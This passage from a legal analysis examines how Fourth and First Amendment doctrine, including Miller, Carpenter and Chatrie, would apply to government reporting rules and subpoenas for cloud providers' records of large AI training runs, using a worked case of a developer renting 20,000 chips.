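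FinCEN issued a rule requiring reports on certain residential sales made without a mortgage, but a Texas federal judge threw it out nationwide. He found that the Bank Secrecy Act did not give FinCEN the authority to demand those reports, according to Best Law Firms' *Texas Court Axes FinCEN's Anti-Money Laundering Rule*. The company that sued had also raised the Fourth Amendment, but Texas Policy Research's *Texas Court Rejects FinCEN Real Estate Reporting Rule* reports that the judge did not rule on its constitutional arguments.

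### Reporting every stock trade

The Consolidated Audit Trail has no minimum. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered it in 2012 so that regulators could reconstruct stock market activity. Brokers and exchanges report the security, price, size and time of each order, along with a code identifying the customer, and they report again when someone changes, cancels or fills the order. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026), a legal group suing the SEC, says the database covers every trade by every American investor.

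Its clients filed a class action in Texas on April 16, 2024. They argue that collecting all this without suspicion violates the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, and that Congress never authorized it. Law360's case page, *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*, shows that the SEC asked the court in June 2025 to pause the case because changes to the audit trail might leave nothing to decide. The court does not appear to have ruled on the Fourth Amendment claim.

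A drafter therefore can't cite the audit trail as bulk reporting that survived a Fourth Amendment challenge. The closest compute equivalent would be a rule requiring providers to send the government all their usage records.

### Lowering the compute threshold

A regulator that sets the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations will probably come under pressure to lower it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A developer that finds more efficient methods can build a more capable model without using more compute, so a fixed threshold may miss some of the models officials most want to know about.

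Inflation has broadened cash reporting without any change to the $10,000 threshold. Consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold since the Treasury chose that figure in 1972, so it now covers much smaller transactions in real terms. A compute regulator, by contrast, may have to lower its threshold just to keep covering the most capable models, and companies could challenge each reduction.

If the threshold is ten times lower, the 20,000 chips in the worked case reach it in a tenth of the time. The rental costs below assume $2 per chip-hour.

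| Threshold in operations | Time on 20,000 chips | Runs of that size the cluster could finish in a year | Chips needed to reach it in 145 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 145 days | 2 | 20,000 | $139 million |
| 10^25 | 14.5 days | 25 | 2,000 | $14 million |
| 10^24 | 35 hours | 252 | 200 | $1.4 million |

With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a report may come too late to serve as a warning. The January 2024 proposal gave providers 15 days to report, so a provider that learned of a two-week run on the day it started could file on time after the training had finished. Commerce's proposal for developers avoided this problem by asking for plans six months ahead, but few developers could say that far in advance which 35-hour experiments they would run.

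The Fourth Amendment probably leaves more room for a lower compute threshold than it did for the $200 cash threshold. How much ordinary activity the new threshold covers matters more than the size of the cut, which is a hundredfold for compute (from 10^26 to 10^24) and was fiftyfold for cash. The border order covered nearly everything Novedades did. If 400 of the provider's 40,000 customers ever exceeded 10^24, the lower compute threshold would still cover only one percent of customers.

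The comparison looks worse for the developer with 20,000 chips, which could exceed 10^24 operations every day and a half. A duty to report each run might therefore cover much of its routine research. The dates and sizes of 252 runs could also show a competitor or an official when the company had changed direction. An as-applied challenge to that duty would be considerably stronger than a challenge to two reports a year. Requiring only a quarterly total, or only reports on runs that produced a model the company released, would address much of this objection and still show officials who was working at that scale.

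Cost would be a bigger problem under administrative law. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds. A project that can spend $1.4 million on computing might belong to a startup or a university laboratory with no compliance staff. If Commerce reused its old estimate for a threshold that affected hundreds of such groups, it would be open to the criticism that Koh made of FinCEN.

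The agency would also have to explain its choice of threshold. Kaplan's statement is useful evidence that 10^26 misses important models, but it does not show that 10^25 is the right replacement. Opponents could cite it too, because Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A company could argue from this that any compute threshold is a poor way to find dangerous models. The agency could respond that Kaplan also wrote that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Its best reply, though, might be his remark that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders can't estimate these figures reliably, the government has a good reason to ask for them.

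The January 2024 proposal left its technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which agencies can usually issue without public comment. After the border cases, setting or lowering a threshold that way would be risky, because the threshold determines who must report. An agency would be safer putting the threshold in the regulation itself and taking comments on each change. The Defense Production Act has its own comment procedure, so the steps for a rule on developers would differ somewhat, but the agency would still need to give reasons and consider costs.

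Officials who need information below the general threshold could write to particular developers instead. In 1991 the Treasury required a single money remitter in Houston to report transactions above $100, after an informant had uncovered evidence of wrongdoing. Koh distinguished that order from the border order because it concerned a named business and its own conduct. Commerce could similarly question a developer when it had a specific reason to, as it did with its survey of identified companies in January 2024. Such requests would not reveal unknown developers, and finding them is the main purpose of a general report.

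### Asking for facts or for judgments

An auditor could check the answers to some questions about a training run, such as when it started, which company paid for it and how many operations it used. These questions resemble those in *Shultz* and the Corporate Transparency Act. The rule would have to define which operations count, including whether to add those from failed attempts and later fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model.

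The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to say whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which is much harder. Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. Even afterwards, two competent teams might disagree about whether it gives an attacker meaningful help or only repeats what is in a textbook. A company that faces penalties for a wrong answer may report everything to protect itself, and a less careful one may convince itself that it has nothing to report.

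Test results fall in between. A developer can state as fact that its model solved 62 of 100 problems on a named hacking test, even if experts disagree about what the score means. A rule could therefore ask for the results of tests the developer has already run, with each test's name, date and conditions, and leave government specialists to judge the danger. But a developer could avoid bad results by not testing. To prevent this, the rule would have to require particular tests, which would cost more and need clearer authority from Congress.

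The distinction also matters under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are generally lenient when a business must disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, and stricter when it must give an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. Although the reports went only to the state, the court objected that the law made companies offer opinions on potential harms. A developer could raise a similar objection to a duty to assess whether its model might help someone build a weapon, although the government could point to a stronger security interest. The challengers in the Corporate Transparency Act case mentioned the First Amendment but made no argument about it, so Brasher's ruling does not help either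 side on this issue.

A drafter could reasonably use compute to decide who must report and ask everyone above the threshold for the same few facts: the company's name and owners, the number of operations, the dates and the cloud provider. Questions about test results could go in a separate part of the rule, so that the basic report would survive if a court struck them down. The rule should direct those questions to the developer, because a provider would usually have to ask its customer for the answers.

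## Testing access to records the provider keeps under United States v. Miller

Under *Shultz*, a provider's customer files raise a Fourth Amendment question only when an official asks for a file. Whether the customer can then object depends mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the leading source of the third-party doctrine. Under that doctrine, a person usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to a business.

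### A distillery and two subpoenas

In December 1972 a deputy sheriff in Georgia, acting on a tip, stopped a truck carrying distillery equipment. Three weeks later a fire broke out in a warehouse that Mitch Miller rented. Inside, firefighters and sheriff's officers found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey.

Federal agents then took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of two banks where Miller had accounts. A court clerk had issued the forms blank, and the US Attorney's office had filled them in. The subpoenas required all records of Miller's accounts since October 1, almost four months earlier. Neither bank told Miller about the subpoenas. One gave an agent copies of a deposit slip and one or two checks. The other provided copies of all his checks and deposit slips from the period, along with two financial statements and three monthly statements. The grand jury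 did not meet until 19 days after the date given in the subpoenas.

The records gave investigators only "one or two" leads, but prosecutors used the checks at trial to help prove a conspiracy. The indictment listed ordinary transactions as steps in the conspiracy: renting the truck and buying radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

Miller had asked the trial judge to exclude the bank records. He argued that the subpoenas were defective because a prosecutor, not a court, had issued them, nobody had reported back to a court, and the grand jury was not in session. The judge refused, but the Fifth Circuit agreed with Miller, relying on *Boyd v. United States* (1886), which protected a person's private papers from compulsory production in a criminal case. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that the government had evaded *Boyd* by making banks copy all their customers' checks and then using defective subpoenas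 to get the copies. It also held that the banks' cooperation made no difference, because the rights at stake were Miller's.

### Why Miller lost

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Powell wrote the opinion, two years after warning in *Shultz* that broader bank reports might trouble him.

Powell first reasoned that Miller neither owned nor possessed the papers, which were the banks' business records of transactions to which the banks were parties. He then considered the original checks and deposit slips rather than the microfilm copies, and still found no legitimate expectation of privacy. He wrote that checks are instruments for use in commerce rather than confidential communications. Miller had voluntarily conveyed everything in the documents to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business.

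Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the information will reach the government, even if he shared it for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential. Powell took the rule from cases about informants and undercover agents, such as *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). The comparison is rather loose, because a criminal who confides in a friend relies on the friend's loyalty, whereas even a loyal bank has to obey a valid subpoena.

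Miller also objected that, through the Bank Secrecy Act, the government had ordered the banks to make the copies it later demanded. Powell rejected this argument because many banks had traditionally kept such records, although the practice was declining, and the Act only ensured that the records would be available for an investigative method that courts had long accepted. He added that the banks would not have intruded on Miller's rights even if they had acted solely as government agents. A cloud customer therefore probably can't avoid *Miller* by showing that the provider collected an identity file only because a regulation required it.

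Because Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, the Court did not decide whether the subpoenas were defective. The banks could have contested them but did not. Powell called the banks' failure to notify Miller "without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be."

Powell left some questions open. The case involved narrowly directed subpoenas, Miller had raised no First Amendment claim, and officials had not used unreviewed discretion to make a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs, the danger Powell had described in *Shultz*. Powell also noted that the banks had responded to legal process rather than to an informal request. Brennan, dissenting, found this hard to reconcile with Powell's view that a defect in the subpoenas would not affect Miller's interest.

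### How Shultz and Miller fit together

In *Shultz*, the Court upheld compulsory record-keeping partly because officials would still need legal process to see the records. In *Miller*, it held that the customer cannot contest it under the Fourth Amendment, even if the process is defective. The two rulings are consistent because legal process protects the bank, which can refuse a defective subpoena, but only the bank can use that protection.

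Marshall, who had predicted this result, dissented briefly in *Miller*, writing, "I wash my hands of today's extended redundancy." He still objected to the copying itself, so he would have excluded the checks from the trial no matter how carefully the prosecutors had drafted their subpoenas.

If a drafter promises that customer files will stay with the cloud provider until officials use legal process, the arrangement is the same as in Miller. The provider alone decides whether to challenge the demand, unless a statute gives customers a role, as a 1978 act of Congress did for bank customers.

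### The complaint that the doctrine is circular

Critics often object that Powell assumed what he had to prove. A depositor risks officials getting his records without a warrant only if the law allows it, and whether the law allowed it was the question before the Court. Powell also cited the Bank Secrecy Act's purpose of helping investigators as a sign that Congress assumed bank records were not private. If Congress's assumption counted for much, Congress could weaken a constitutional right by legislating as if the right did not exist.

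Brennan disputed the idea that customers share their records voluntarily. He took most of his dissent from *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), where the California Supreme Court had interpreted nearly identical words in the state constitution. That court reasoned that customers expect a bank to use their information only for banking unless legal process compels otherwise. It said that opening an account is not entirely voluntary, because nobody can take part in modern economic life without one, and that the records add up to a "virtual current biography." It also held that a bank with no stake in the matter can't consent to a search on its customer's behalf. Brennan added that a procedure with no notice to the customer was fatally defective.

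His reasoning would help a cloud customer more with stored files than with threshold reports. He accepted an earlier decision against a taxpayer who had given papers to her accountant, because she knew that much of the information had to go on her tax return. Miller's banks, by contrast, had to disclose his records only in response to lawful process. A developer is in much the same position as the taxpayer if it knows its provider must report every run above 10^26 operations.

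In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court extended the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials. Police had a telephone company install a pen register, a device that records those numbers. The Court held that this was not a search because the caller had voluntarily conveyed the numbers to the company, even though automatic equipment had handled the calls instead of an operator. The same reasoning would presumably apply to details that a cloud customer types into a sign-up form, even if no employee reads them.

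Blackmun recognized that a test based on people's expectations of privacy could be circular. He wrote in a footnote that if the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home, but courts could not then treat the protection as gone. He did not apply this reasoning to telephone numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a broad reading of the two cases leaves a potentially vast amount of digital information without Fourth Amendment protection because customers routinely share it with technology companies.

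### The case for the doctrine

*The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009), by the law professor Orin Kerr, is probably the doctrine's best defense. Kerr argued that without the doctrine, criminals could use other people's services to hide what they once had to do in public. Someone who needed pipe for a still once had to buy it in person, where an officer might see him. If he could order it through a company and every record of the order were private, the police could no longer observe the purchase.

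The argument fits compute fairly well. Outsiders can notice a developer building a data center for 20,000 chips, because it needs a site, deliveries and a great deal of electricity. If the developer rents the chips instead, the only evidence may be in the provider's records. That is a good reason to let officials learn who rented the chips and how many, but a weaker reason to let them see everything else the provider holds.

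Kerr also valued the doctrine's clarity, because investigators know in advance which rule applies without judging how sensitive each record is. He thought courts should describe the doctrine as a rule about consent, under which a customer who knowingly gives information to a business accepts that the business may pass it on. This avoids some of the circularity, since it doesn't depend on guessing what society expects. The consent is weak, however, if a regulation makes every cloud company ask for the same details. A developer that can spend $139 million renting chips could perhaps buy its own instead, but a small laboratory would have to consent or go without the computing power.

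Finally, Kerr argued that critics overlook other protections, including the First Amendment, legal privileges, agencies' internal rules and the rights of the businesses that hold the records. For an identity file, the provider's rights matter most, but they protect the file only to the extent that the provider is willing to assert them.

Erin Murphy disputed Kerr's claims about technology and clarity in *The Case Against the Case for Third-Party Doctrine*. The facts of *Miller* illustrate one difficulty with the idea that the doctrine merely restores what police could once observe. An officer who followed Miller to a hardware store would have learned about one purchase, while the banks' microfilm covered almost four months of purchases.

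### What the justices said in June 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned phone location records, did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated bank records and dialed numbers as more limited kinds of information, still governed by those cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, called the doctrine indefensible and asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial." Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, defended *Miller* and would have applied it to the location records too.

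Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who writes for TeachPrivacy (2026), thinks the Court is shrinking the doctrine until it rarely applies. He also objects that the majority relied partly on phones being indispensable to daily life, when bank accounts and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s too. He may be right that the doctrine is shrinking, but names, addresses and payment details are close to what Miller's banks held, so identity files are likely to be among the last records it stops covering. No lower court appears to have held since June that it no longer covers them.

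### Records of 14,355 Coinbase customers

*Miller* involved one suspect's records, whereas in 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asked Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for records on every US customer who had made a transaction between 2013 and 2015. The IRS used a "John Doe" summons, which lets it investigate taxpayers whose names it does not know. The tax code requires the IRS to first show a court that the summons concerns an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis for thinking the group may have broken tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere.

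Coinbase refused to comply. The IRS then limited its demand to customers with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a single year, which left 14,355 accounts. Coinbase still objected, and in November 2017 a federal judge in California narrowed the demand again. The judge allowed the IRS to obtain names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers, transaction logs and account statements. Coinbase did not have to hand over its customers' correspondence or its records of verifying their identities.

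In 2019, the IRS sent one Coinbase customer, James Harper, a letter suggesting that he might not have reported his transactions properly. He said he had, and sued to make the agency return or destroy his records. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him on September 24, 2024. Judge Lipez (2024), in *Harper v. Werfel*, found the Coinbase records directly analogous to Miller's checks and statements. He noted that Coinbase's terms of service had warned customers about disclosure to law enforcement.

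Harper had an argument that Miller lacked. Bitcoin transactions appear on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so an official who learns a customer's pseudonym may be able to read years of that customer's dealings. Lipez accepted that the summons probably had this effect but did not think it changed the outcome. A court could reject the same argument from a cloud customer whose identity file let officials connect the customer with a model it had released under another name.

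Harper also objected to the scale of the demand. Lipez answered in a footnote that the rule against "fishing expeditions" comes from the requirement that a search be reasonable, which a court considers only if there has been a search. An individual's expectation of privacy does not become stronger because the government is collecting other people's records too. This follows from *Miller*, but it means customers cannot base their claim on the scale of the collection, which is what most worries people about bulk collection. The Texas judge in the border cash case was less willing to assume that customers had no privacy interest in bulk reports, so other courts may not go as far as Lipez.

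Harper's claim that the records were his property also failed, because Coinbase had generated most of them and the rest was basic biographical information he had to provide to open an account. He also had no constitutional right to notice. Lipez cited a 1984 Supreme Court decision allowing agencies to subpoena records from third parties without telling the person under investigation.

Harper asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, by then called *Harper v. O'Donnell*, but it declined on June 30, 2025, as ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to IRS summons* (2025) reported. The justices gave no explanation. All the practical protection Coinbase's customers got had therefore come from a tax statute and Coinbase's willingness to go to court, not from the Fourth Amendment.

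### One identity file, then all 40,000

Suppose a grand jury in the worked case is investigating whether the developer stole code for its training run, and it subpoenas the developer's identity file from the provider. The developer would almost certainly have no Fourth Amendment objection, because it gave the provider its name, address and payment details to rent the chips. Under *Miller*, it would not matter if the subpoena contained a mistake, or that the provider asked about beneficial owners only because a federal rule required it.

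The January 2024 proposal's retention requirement would also weaken a property argument. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch considered location records the user's property partly because the user could edit, export and delete them. A customer could not make the provider delete an identity file during the required retention period, so the file would look even more like the provider's own record.

If an agency demanded all 40,000 files to find out who might be training large models, then on Lipez's reasoning each customer would be in the same position as Miller. Customers could argue that Powell approved only narrowly directed subpoenas and left open whether wide-ranging inquiries are allowed.

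That argument would probably fail for most companies, because a list of businesses that rent servers reveals little about anyone's private life. It might work better for an individual or a political group that rents machines to run a website, especially alongside a First Amendment claim, which the defendant in Miller did not raise.

The provider would have a better objection than its customers. A subpoena must seek relevant records and must not be too broad, and only one of the 40,000 customers ran anything near 10^26 operations. The agency could largely avoid this problem by adding a cut-off, as the IRS did. It might request the file of any customer billed for more than 60 million chip-hours in the past year. In the worked case that would produce one file, because the developer used about 70 million.

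With such a subpoena, the agency would learn who was behind the run without needing a reporting rule, but only after most of the training was done. The agency would also have to ask every provider, and it would miss a developer that had split the work equally between two of them.

### A bill that would require warrants

Congress could give customers the protection that the Court denied Miller. On April 23, 2026, Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced the *Surveillance Accountability Act* (H.R. 8470). It would bar the government from obtaining "any data, metadata, or personal information" from a third party without a warrant, even if the third party was willing to cooperate. The bill explicitly covers cloud storage companies and has exceptions for emergencies and for searches with consent. It would also let people sue officials, including federal employees, who violated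 their Fourth Amendment rights.

Under the bill, a grand jury subpoena would no longer be enough to get even the developer's name from the provider. Standing records would then help only with known suspects, since investigators could not show probable cause for every customer. The bill would probably also bar a provider's threshold report, since the report would give the government a customer's data without a warrant.

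The bill would be less likely to cover a developer's report about its own run, because no third party holds the information. But it defines a search to include investigatory acts aimed at a specific company to obtain nonpublic information, and Commerce's follow-up questions to a particular developer might qualify.

Providers might try to avoid the warrant requirement through their contracts. The bill would allow a customer to waive it, but only if the waiver was "knowing, voluntary, and explicit." A sentence deep in the terms of service, like the warning that counted against Harper, would probably not qualify. A separate consent form might, although a customer who had to sign it to rent any chips could argue that the waiver was not voluntary.

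In July 2026, the bill's latest listed action was still its referral to the House Judiciary Committee, according to Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 8470* (2026), a page on a site that helps people write to their representatives.

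## Deciding which cloud records Carpenter and Chatrie protect

Unless Congress passes something like that bill, a cloud customer who wants Fourth Amendment protection for more than an identity file will have to rely on two decisions about phone location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026), the Supreme Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to companies' records of their customers' movements. Neither case involved rented computers. Their reasoning probably protects what a developer stores on a provider's machines, but it is unclear whether it protects the provider's logs of how the developer used those machines.

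### A week of phone locations

In 2011, police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. One of them confessed and identified 15 accomplices, including Timothy Carpenter. Prosecutors then obtained court orders under the SCA for records of the antennas Carpenter's phone had connected to. The orders required reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant and material to the investigation, a much lower standard than probable cause. According to the US Supreme Court, one carrier supplied 127 days of records, and a second supplied two of the seven days requested. The records gave 12,898 locations, an average of 101 a day, and placed Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

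In Carpenter, five of the nine justices held that obtaining cell-site location records was a search, for which the government generally needed a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that seven days of records was enough to make it a search, but he did not decide whether a shorter period would be enough.

Roberts emphasized how much the records revealed. People carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers kept records on everyone for up to five years, so police could reconstruct the past movements of a person they had no reason to suspect at the time.

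The government argued that these were the carriers' business records, like the bank's records in *Miller*. The carriers did keep them for business reasons, such as finding weak spots in their networks and applying roaming charges. Roberts answered that *Miller* and *Smith* depended partly on what the records contained, and that checks and dialed numbers revealed far less than a log of someone's movements. He also thought phone users did not really choose to share their location, because modern life requires a phone and the user only has to switch it on for it to create the log.

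Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called this line "unprincipled and unworkable." He noted that the government could still get a record of every credit card purchase a person made over months without a warrant, but would need one for a week of rough locations. His objection is fair, and the inconsistency he identified makes the decision hard to apply to cloud logs, which resemble both kinds of record.

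Roberts described *Carpenter* as narrow. It did not disturb *Miller*, *Smith* or the use of ordinary tools such as security cameras, and it did not address other business records that happen to reveal location. It also did not consider "other collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security." Roberts left that question open and did not exempt such programs, but Commerce justified both of its 2024 proposals on security grounds and would probably argue that *Carpenter* does not apply to them. A prosecutor who wanted the same records for an ordinary theft case could not make that argument.

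### Whether a subpoena can be a search

In his dissent in *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) argued that an order to produce documents is not a search. Officers who search an office enter it, look through unrelated papers and sometimes break things, whereas a company that receives a subpoena finds the documents itself. English courts were already ordering people to produce papers in the early 1600s, and Alito found no evidence that the framers meant the Fourth Amendment to restrict the practice. He accepted that modern courts require such orders to be reasonable, which is a lower standard than probable cause. He also worried about how the ruling would affect document demands from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

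Roberts replied that the Court had never let the government subpoena a third party for records in which the suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He warned that if a subpoena were always enough, officials could collect private letters or the contents of a phone out of mere curiosity. He still expected subpoenas to suffice in the great majority of investigations.

Kerr (2018), in *Does Carpenter Revolutionize the Law of Subpoenas?*, reported that the legal scholar Marty Lederman called this analysis "groundbreaking" and thought it might transform how the country uses subpoenas. *Carpenter* seems to have a smaller effect on business regulation. In a footnote, Roberts listed *Shultz* and *Morton Salt* among earlier cases that involved either weaker privacy interests or a corporation's own books. *Carpenter* therefore does little to help a developer that objects to reporting its own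 run.

When a customer's provider receives the demand, the agency can no longer defeat the customer's objection merely by pointing out that it used a subpoena. But the customer must first show that the particular records are private.

### Two hours of phone locations

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but witnesses and video suggested he had been talking on a phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could locate it to within 20 meters.

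Google first gave police anonymous records of 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It then provided two hours of movements, inside and outside that radius, for nine of them. Finally, it named three, including Okello Chatrie.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's records. Kagan wrote for five justices, and Gorsuch agreed with the result. Kagan took two questions from *Carpenter*: how revealing the records are, and whether the customer has truly shared them with the company.

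Location History was more revealing than the records in Carpenter because it was far more precise and could show which floor of a building someone was on. The government argued that users shared the data voluntarily, since the service was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan noted that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on without telling them how often it would record their location or how the data might reach the government. She added that sending an email or uploading a photo is also a deliberate act, and that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones.

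Kagan thought Location History belonged to the user more than antenna records do, because people consult and edit it like a journal. She compared it with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The case did not involve any of them, so the comparison is not a holding, but it is a strong hint to lower courts about files in the cloud.

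The government also argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan rejected this because the Fourth Amendment protects a private thing no matter how much of it officials see. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She added that a time limit offers little reassurance when officials can pick the hours they want from an "all-encompassing database."

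The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the search was reasonable. That depends on whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of its three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found at least the second and third steps unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without asking a judge. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Even if the Fourth Circuit agrees with Jackson, Chatrie may lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant.

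### Gorsuch on property and Alito on facts

Gorsuch would have asked whether the government had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects," instead of asking about expectations of privacy. He considered Location History an effect, meaning personal property. Google's agreement called the data the user's information and promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Virginia's computer crime law also treats data as property. In Gorsuch's view, a person who stores data with Google still owns it, just as a driver who hands the keys to a valet still owns the car.

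*Carpenter's Curiosities* (2018), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, read Justice Gorsuch's *Carpenter* dissent as possibly protecting phone records even if property law gave the customer no interest in them. By 2026 he was relying more on contracts and state statutes. That approach could help a commercial developer, which has a detailed contract but no family life to protect. One historical source he quoted defined "effects" to include "commercial items and goods." However, no other justice joined his opinion.

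Alito thought *Miller* should have decided the case, because Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location in return for a service. He answered the property argument by pointing out that police received a spreadsheet of Chatrie's movements that Google had made from its files, not the files themselves. He wrote that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about the robbery, police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union.

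A regulator would be unwise to rely on Alito's argument, though it might appeal because a compute report is also a summary of facts from someone else's files. Alito was answering a claim about ownership, and the majority found a search even though police had received only a summary.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined parts of Alito's dissent. She accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed. Alito went further, predicting that the new rule would extend beyond location and asking whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, is much more favorable to the decision but also expects it to force a rethink of when many kinds of government data gathering require a warrant. Alito and Solove may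 both be right about where the law is heading, but the holding so far covers only phone locations.

### Sorting the developer's data

We can apply Kagan's two questions to each kind of data in the worked case. The answers differ even within a single file, because the January 2024 proposal combined names and card numbers with a dated log of internet connections.

| Data | How revealing is it? | Has the customer truly shared it? | Likely result |
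|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, without connection dates | Shows who the customer is and how it pays | Yes, to open the account | No protection |
| Dated log of IP addresses | May show where and when people work | Partly, since connecting creates the log automatically | Probably no protection for most companies, less certain for individuals |
| Usage totals (chips and hours) | Shows the size and dates of the run | Yes, for billing | Probably no protection |
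| Detailed usage logs | May show how the run progressed | Unclear | Unsettled |
| Stored content | Shows the data, methods and finished model | No, the provider only stores and processes it | Probably protected |

*Miller* still covers most of the identity file, but whether it covers the IP log is less certain. Several appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address, according to Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a law journal article on how the Fourth and First Amendments apply to compute rules. One of those courts, in 2021, distinguished IP addresses from the records in *Carpenter* because a user has to do something to generate them. That distinction looks weaker now that Kagan has rejected a similar argument about switching on Location History.

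Two years of log entries reveal little about any one employee when hundreds connect through the same office network, but if the customer is a consultant working alone, they might show when she was at home, at a client's office or abroad. A rule that required only the IP address used to open the account would avoid most of this problem.

Stored content is the easiest category for a customer to defend. The developer puts its training data, code and weights on the provider's machines for its own use, and the provider does not need to read them to supply computing power. The Sixth Circuit protected emails held by an internet provider in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In *Carpenter*, Roberts wrote that it would be sensible to protect modern equivalents of a person's own papers, even when a third party holds them.

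Officials who copied a developer's weights would probably be conducting a search under Kagan's comparison with documents, and the argument is stronger under Gorsuch's property approach. The developer made the weights and controls who can use them, and the run that produced them cost $139 million in the worked case. Weights are an unusual kind of paper, though, and a court could doubt that they contain anything private, because nobody can read a person's thoughts in them as one might in an email.

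### The dispute over usage records

A government lawyer would argue that usage records are like the bank statements in Miller. The provider creates them and needs them to bill customers and run its data centers. A customer who pays by the hour knows that the provider records the hours. Renting 20,000 chips is also a negotiated purchase, unlike carrying a phone. The records track machines inside a data center, so they don't show anyone visiting a doctor or a church.

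The developer's lawyer would start by noting that Carpenter's records were also business logs. His carriers made them for their own purposes, and no law required them to. Like those records, a provider's logs accumulate automatically for every customer and let officials look back at a period before they suspected anyone.

The logs can also be very detailed. If the provider recorded each chip's utilization once a minute, a 145-day run on 20,000 chips would produce about 4.2 billion readings. An expert might be able to use them to tell when the run failed, how long the developer took to restart it, and perhaps when the developer changed its methods. It is not obvious that a customer who agrees to pay for chip-hours has also agreed to share this information.

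The government has the better argument about totals. The developer and the provider both need to know that 20,000 chips ran for 3,480 hours, and the figure reveals only the scale and timing of a commercial project. Detailed logs are a closer question, but the number of readings isn't a good measure of intrusion, because Carpenter's 12,898 locations revealed far more about his private life than 4.2 billion chip readings would reveal about anyone's.

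An individual customer might have a stronger claim. If someone rents a small server to run the cameras and heating in her house, minute-by-minute records of its activity could show when she was home and awake. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that officers conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house, and hourly server activity could reveal similar details. Few such customers would come near a compute threshold, but a standing records rule that covered usage logs would include them.

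### Lu's distinction between metrics and content

Lu considers nearly all of these records unprotected. She argues that the third-party doctrine probably still applies to the amount of compute a customer bought, the customer's usage logs and similar metrics, because providers use them for routine business purposes. She thinks encrypted content would remain protected. Her article came out in fall 2025, so she could not take *Chatrie* into account.

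Her practical advice has held up well. She recommends that regulators ask for objective measurements, such as processing power used or training time, and avoid demands that would make providers examine customers' data. She acknowledges that the facts that are easiest to measure may not be the ones most closely linked to danger.

Her legal reason is less convincing for detailed logs. Carpenter's carriers also used his records for routine business, and the records contained no part of any call or message, yet the Supreme Court protected them. A log can therefore deserve protection even if it has no content in the usual legal sense. A court that wanted to leave usage records unprotected would have a stronger argument if it relied on how little they reveal about a person.

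*Chatrie* also protects content more broadly than Lu's argument required. The Court treated Location History as private even though Google could read it and used it to improve its apps. A customer who never encrypted its training data would therefore also have a good argument for protection.

### What encryption and contracts add

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Lu writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data, and that Amazon and Microsoft let them keep their own keys. All three also offer confidential computing, which isolates data in special hardware while the chips process it, so the provider's staff can't read the data even during training.

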